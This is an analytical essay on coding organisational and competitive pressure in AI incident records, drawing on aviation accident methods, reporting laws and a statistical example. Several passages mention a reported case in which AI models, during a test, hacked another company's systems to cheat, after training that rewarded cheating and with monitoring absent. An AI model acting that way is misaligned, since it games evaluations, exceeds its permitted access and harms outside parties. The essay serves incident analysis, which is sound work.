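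Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, turned Reason's Swiss cheese model into a coding scheme, known as HFACS. They thought that Reason had never defined the holes in the cheese well enough for investigators to look for them. Using more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, they developed a list with four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are errors and violations by the crew.
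- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include fatigue and poor communication.
- **Unsafe supervision** includes pairing two inexperienced pilots for a difficult flight.
- **Organisational influences** cover resources, the working climate, and operational processes such as schedules, time pressure and incentives.

A coder using HFACS could record a rushed AI launch under operational processes and an understaffed safety team under resources, but HFACS has no category for competitors. It began in the armed forces, which do most things internally, so it also had no category for other outside bodies. When the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) applied HFACS to civil aviation, it added a group called "outside influences". The ATSB's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) lists five: maintenance, airports, regulators, air traffic control and other people.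 Competitors would fit in this group, but the ATSB did not include them.

Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram of an accident's causes. The investigator puts the accident at the bottom, the actions of workers and physical events just above it, then the company's decisions, and finally regulators, government and society. Arrows connect each condition to whatever it led to. In the invented chatbot case, the rival's announcement would go near the top, with arrows running down through the earlier launch and the dropped test to the injury. Unlike a list of codes, the diagram preserves these links, but every AcciMap is different, which makes it hard to count factors across hundreds of incidents.

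Nancy Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), applies her view that accidents are failures of control. The investigator identifies who was responsible for controlling what, from lawmakers down to operators, and works out what each of them should have done, what they did, and why it made sense to them at the time. In the Hugging Face breach, the investigator would ask what OpenAI's executives understood about the missing monitoring and why a delay seemed unacceptable, and would record competition as part of the setting in which they decided. CAST gives a fuller explanation than a code does, but it requires access to the decision-makers, which editors working from news reports do not have.

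The ATSB also defines a contributing factor in a way that suits long causal chains. A factor contributes if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. It also contributes if, without it, *another contributing factor* would probably not have existed. This second test lets an investigator work backwards one step at a time. To count the rival's announcement in the chatbot case, the investigator would have to show that without it the company would probably have kept its original launch date, but would not have to show that the user would probably have escaped injury.

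The definition therefore admits more factors than a but-for test applied directly to the harm. With the earlier illustrative figures for the Hugging Face breach, each of the three steps would count as "probable", although the whole chain probably did not hold. A reader who sees "competition: contributing factor" may wrongly conclude that the harm would probably not have occurred without competition. To prevent this, the record needs to show which step each factor explains.

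### How often coders find organisational factors, and whether they agree

A scheme can have an organisational level that coders hardly ever use. ATSB researchers applied HFACS to 2,025 Australian civil aviation accidents from 1993 to 2003 and recorded 3,547 factors:

| Level | Factors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 2,030 | 57% |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 1,234 | 35% |
| Unsafe supervision | 103 | 3% |
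| Organisational influences | 18 | 0.5% |
| Outside influences | 162 | 5% |

The figure for organisations is low partly because the ATSB had not investigated all the accidents, and it notes that higher-level factors are harder to identify without an investigation. Some of the aircraft presumably had no large organisation operating them either. In 40 accidents in the Royal Air Force of Oman, organisational influences made up 9.8% of the factors. That was still the lowest share of any level, but it was about 20 times the Australian share.

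Coders given the same account of an accident may disagree about the organisation's part in it. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested 123 US naval aviators training as safety officers. After two hours of practice, each coded one of two real accidents with the US Department of Defense's version of HFACS, which has 147 detailed codes. Of the 65 aviators who coded a helicopter accident, 67.7% chose the code for an organisational culture that allows unsafe mission demands or pressure.

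Agreement of 67.7% is much weaker than it sounds. O'Connor used a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected from random choices and 1 is unanimity, and treated 0.6 as substantial agreement. When coders can only apply a code or not, an even split scores 0 and a 67.7% majority scores 0.11. About 89% of the coders would have to make the same choice to reach 0.6.

Average scores can hide this problem. In the other accident, involving a fixed-wing aircraft, the nine codes for organisational resources had an average score of 0.93, but only because nearly everyone agreed that none of them applied. Two experts thought that the organisation's values or culture had contributed to that accident, and only 22% of the aviators agreed. Average scores for AI incident databases could easily mislead in the same way, since most entries would have no organisational code. Their editors should therefore report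 how often coders agree on an organisational factor when at least one of them has chosen it.

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports better results. After two days of training, 125 people sorted 95 causes into the 19 categories of the original scheme. Agreement was acceptable at all four levels but fell short in five categories, three of them about supervision and none about the organisation. However, the participants were given causes that had already been identified and written as short statements. Recognising an organisational factor in a sentence is easier than finding one in an accident report. Shappell, one of the creators of HFACS, advised on the research.

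Results were worse in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, where controllers and human factors specialists coded military air traffic control incidents. The controllers agreed on the category only about 36% of the time and the specialists about 35%, so expertise in human error made no obvious difference. Editors of AI incident records have a harder task, because they must find a deadline in a news story and then judge whether it contributed to the incident.

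### A framework that starts from the AI system

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* draws on these accident methods and cites HFACS, including its organisational level. But its own causal chain starts after that level, with three groups of factors. *System factors* include training data, feedback, learning methods and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* concern the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to notice or understand something, make a good decision or carry out an action properly.

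The framework would capture much of the Hugging Face breach. Training that sometimes rewarded cheating is a system factor, and the unsolvable test questions are a contextual one. Attacking another company to cheat on a test would count as a decision-making error. A coder could perhaps record the missing monitors as a weakness in the surrounding software, but would have no place to record why they were missing. The time limits on the framework's list apply to the agent's task, not to the engineers' schedule.

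The evidence that the paper recommends keeping has the same gap. Developers would keep logs of the agent's actions, information about its tools, and a record of changes to each version of the system. These would help an investigator establish that a safeguard had changed, but not who had approved the change or what deadline they faced. The list is a sensible place to start if the aim is to repair an agent, and the paper acknowledges that it is incomplete. A developer could fill much of the gap by adding to each change record who approved it, any planned checks that the team dropped, and the reason.

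### What companies must tell the authorities

Legal reporting duties could supply information that news stories leave out, but the current rules require little information about organisations. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", which widens the range of harms that providers must report but does not specify how far back they must trace the causes.

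According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Commission's reporting template has two early questions about causes: "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Companies can leave definitive root causes for a final report, which is reasonable, since few could reconstruct a management decision in 10 days. But the company in the chatbot case could answer both questions by describing its faulty filter, without mentioning the test it had dropped.

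The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the third draft, which committed signatories to report the chain of events that led "directly or indirectly" to a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it. They would also provide a root cause analysis covering the system's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. The chain of events could include a launch date, but the emphasis on outputs makes it easy for a company to treat the root cause as technical.

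California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to identify a root cause.

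The Hugging Face breach might not qualify under SB 53, which counts stolen model weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury. Nobody reported either. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is one. New York has since adopted the same definition.

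*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes a template that comes closer to recording organisational causes. Its list of suspected contributing factors includes "organisational context", "governance or policy gaps" and "external factors", and a reporter can revise the answers in later reports. Pressure from a rival would presumably go under "external factors", along with anything else that happened outside the company. The list has a single "unknown" box rather than one for each factor, so if a reporter ticks "model issue" and leaves "organisational context" empty, nobody can tell whether the organisation played no part or the reporter never checked.

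### Four ways to record a deadline or a rival

Incident records could code organisational or competitive pressure as a cause with a simple yes or no. This is easy to count and puts deadlines on the same footing as technical failures, which databases already record. But the evidence rarely justifies either answer. Cautious editors would choose "no" for almost every incident, while less cautious ones would treat press reports and lawsuits as findings, so the count would depend more on the editors than on the companies. A company that expected a "yes" to be cited in court might also stop explaining its incidents.

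**Code it as a contributing factor and grade the evidence.** Editors could then keep incomplete evidence without presenting it as proof. They could use the ATSB's definition to test each step, together with a scale such as this one:

| Grade | Evidence that the factor led to the next step |
|---|---|
| Strong | An official finding, an admission by the company or published documents from the time |
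| Moderate | Documents that journalists have seen, or several insiders with direct knowledge |
| Weak | Timing, an outsider's opinion or an unproven allegation |
| Absent | Someone with access to the records looked and found that the factor played no part |
| Unknown | Nobody has looked, or those who looked could not tell |

Grading the evidence for a factor takes more work than recording a yes or no, and coders who cannot agree on that may not agree on a grade either. People who later count the entries may ignore the grades or mistake them for measures of importance, even though a trivial factor can have strong evidence behind it.

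**Recording these factors as background for every release** is the only one of the four options that would let researchers compare the risk of rushed and unrushed releases. Editors would note schedules, staffing and rivals' launches for all releases, including those that went well, without judging whether any of these mattered. This would not explain any single incident, and it depends on information that companies mostly keep to themselves. Every leading developer has rivals, so a box for "competition" would have the same answer each time. Editors would need a measure that varies, such as the number of planned tests the company dropped or the days since a rival's last release.

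One option is to leave organisational and competitive factors out of incident records. News reports don't show what happens inside most companies, so a database that relies on them might do better to record only what they do show. This avoids guesswork and unfair accusations, and is consistent with Reason's warning against tracing accidents back to conditions that many organisations share. But it discards good evidence in the few cases that have any, and a reader who finds only technical causes in a database may conclude that technical fixes are enough.

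### The Tempe crash and the Hugging Face breach under each option

The table applies the four options to the two cases. The breach has two columns because the emails about monitoring came to light only after OpenAI had published its own reports.

| Option | Tempe crash | Breach, as of August 2026 | Breach, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, yes or no | Safety culture: yes. Deadline: no. Rival: no | Handling of warnings: yes. Deadline: coders could disagree. Rival: no |
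| Contributing factor with a grade | Safety culture: strong. Deadline: weak. Rival: weak | Handling of warnings: strong. Deadline: unknown. Rival: unknown | Handling of warnings: strong. Deadline: moderate. Rival: weak |
| Background | Reported year-end target; a competitor with a similar date; one operator per car | Several rivals; schedule unknown | Several rivals; executives reportedly wanted tests finished in time for releases |
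| Left out | Only the software, the disabled brakes and the operator's phone use remain | Only the faulty isolation, the test questions and the models' training remain | Same as in August |

The yes-or-no option distorts the official finding on the Tempe crash. An editor with only one box for causes has to either give Uber's safety culture the same weight as the operator's inattention, which the NTSB named as the probable cause, or omit one of them.

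The wording of a factor can change its grade. For Tempe, "deadline" gets a weak grade because the link between Uber's deadline and its use of a single operator is mostly timing. "Wish to run more test cars" would get a higher grade because Uber itself mentioned that benefit to investigators. The rival factor also gets a weak grade because the evidence is an executive's general remark about competitors' launch dates.

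In the breach, the deadline's grade rises from "unknown" to "moderate" because journalists had seen the employees' emails, but it cannot reach "strong" until the emails are published. This grade covers only the step from the release date to the missing monitoring, so the step from the missing monitoring to the breach would need a separate grade.

An editor who had coded the deadline as "no" in August would have had to reverse that code in October, while one who had chosen "unknown" would only have had to fill in the answer. In either case, the database should keep the old code and its date, so that researchers can see what was known when.

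Recording background for every release would have missed both cases, because neither involved a release. Uber was testing cars, and OpenAI was running a test mostly on a model it never meant to release. A register would need to include large tests as well as product launches.

### What missing information does to the numbers

An invented example shows how far a database can stray from the truth. Suppose that developers make 200 releases, half of them rushed:

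| | Rushed | Unrushed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Releases that cause an incident | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Risk of an incident | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Incidents whose reports reveal a rush | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The *relative risk* is 12% divided by 6%, or 2. If the two groups were otherwise alike and rushing never prevented an incident, about six of the 12 incidents after rushed releases would have happened anyway, and the other six are excess. An editor who knew which releases were rushed and coded rushing as a cause of all 12 incidents could therefore be wrong in about half the cases, and the figures would not show which ones.

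If reports mention the rush in only a quarter of rushed cases, the database shows three rushed releases among 18 incidents, or 17%, when the true share is 67%. The error gets worse if a researcher assumes that the other 15 were unrushed. Knowing that half of all releases are rushed, the researcher would calculate a risk of 3% for rushed releases and 15% for unrushed ones, so rushed releases would appear five times safer.

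This is why "unknown" must be a separate code from "absent". With three incidents coded as rushed and 15 as unknown, the researcher can say only that between three and 18 followed a rush. That range is correct but too wide to be useful. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of the unknown cases could narrow it. In the example, nine of the 15 unknown cases followed a rush. Investigating five would find about three, which suggests nine among the 15 and 12 in total, although with so few cases chance could easily move the estimate up or down. The sample has to be random because the cases that journalists have already investigated are likely to be the most dramatic ones.

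Missing information can also make one company look worse than another. Suppose two companies each made 50 of the rushed releases and each had six incidents as a result. Employees at one company talk to reporters, who reveal the rush in three cases, while employees at the other stay silent. The database would attribute all three known cases to the first company, although the two were equally careless. Customers or regulators who used these figures would reward secrecy and penalise a company that published a frank post-mortem. For the same reason, the emails from OpenAI cannot show that it was under more pressure than Anthropic or Meta, whose models also hacked real systems during tests. A fair comparison would require equally good information from all three.

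Even complete information about the 18 incidents would not show that rushing is dangerous because, as with the past disasters, that also depends on how common rushing was among the releases without incidents. If 160 of the 200 releases had been rushed, the same 12 incidents would give a risk of 7.5%, and the six incidents among the other 40 would give 15%, so unrushed releases would be riskier. The ATSB identifies the same weakness in accident data, which include higher-level factors only when an accident follows, even though organisations often manage these factors successfully.

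Researchers would need only a sample of the releases that went well. In the original example, 182 releases caused no incident, 88 of them rushed and 94 unrushed. A random half would contain about 44 rushed and 47 unrushed releases. The ratio of rushed to unrushed releases is 12 to 6 among the incidents and 44 to 47 in this sample. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 2.1, close to the true relative risk of 2.

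However, they would need many releases. Even with complete data on all 200 releases, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.8 to 5.1, so chance alone could explain the difference. They would also have to define "rushed" before knowing which releases had failed, for example as dropping at least one planned safety test. Otherwise, people would be more likely to call a release rushed if they knew it had failed.

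Insurers might be able to collect some of this information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. These measures would improve records of incidents, but not of releases that caused no harm. To cover both, an insurer could ask every customer about schedules and dropped tests when it sells a policy, before anyone knows which releases will cause harm. Customers would have a reason to describe their schedules as comfortable, so the insurer would need to check some answers against their internal plans.
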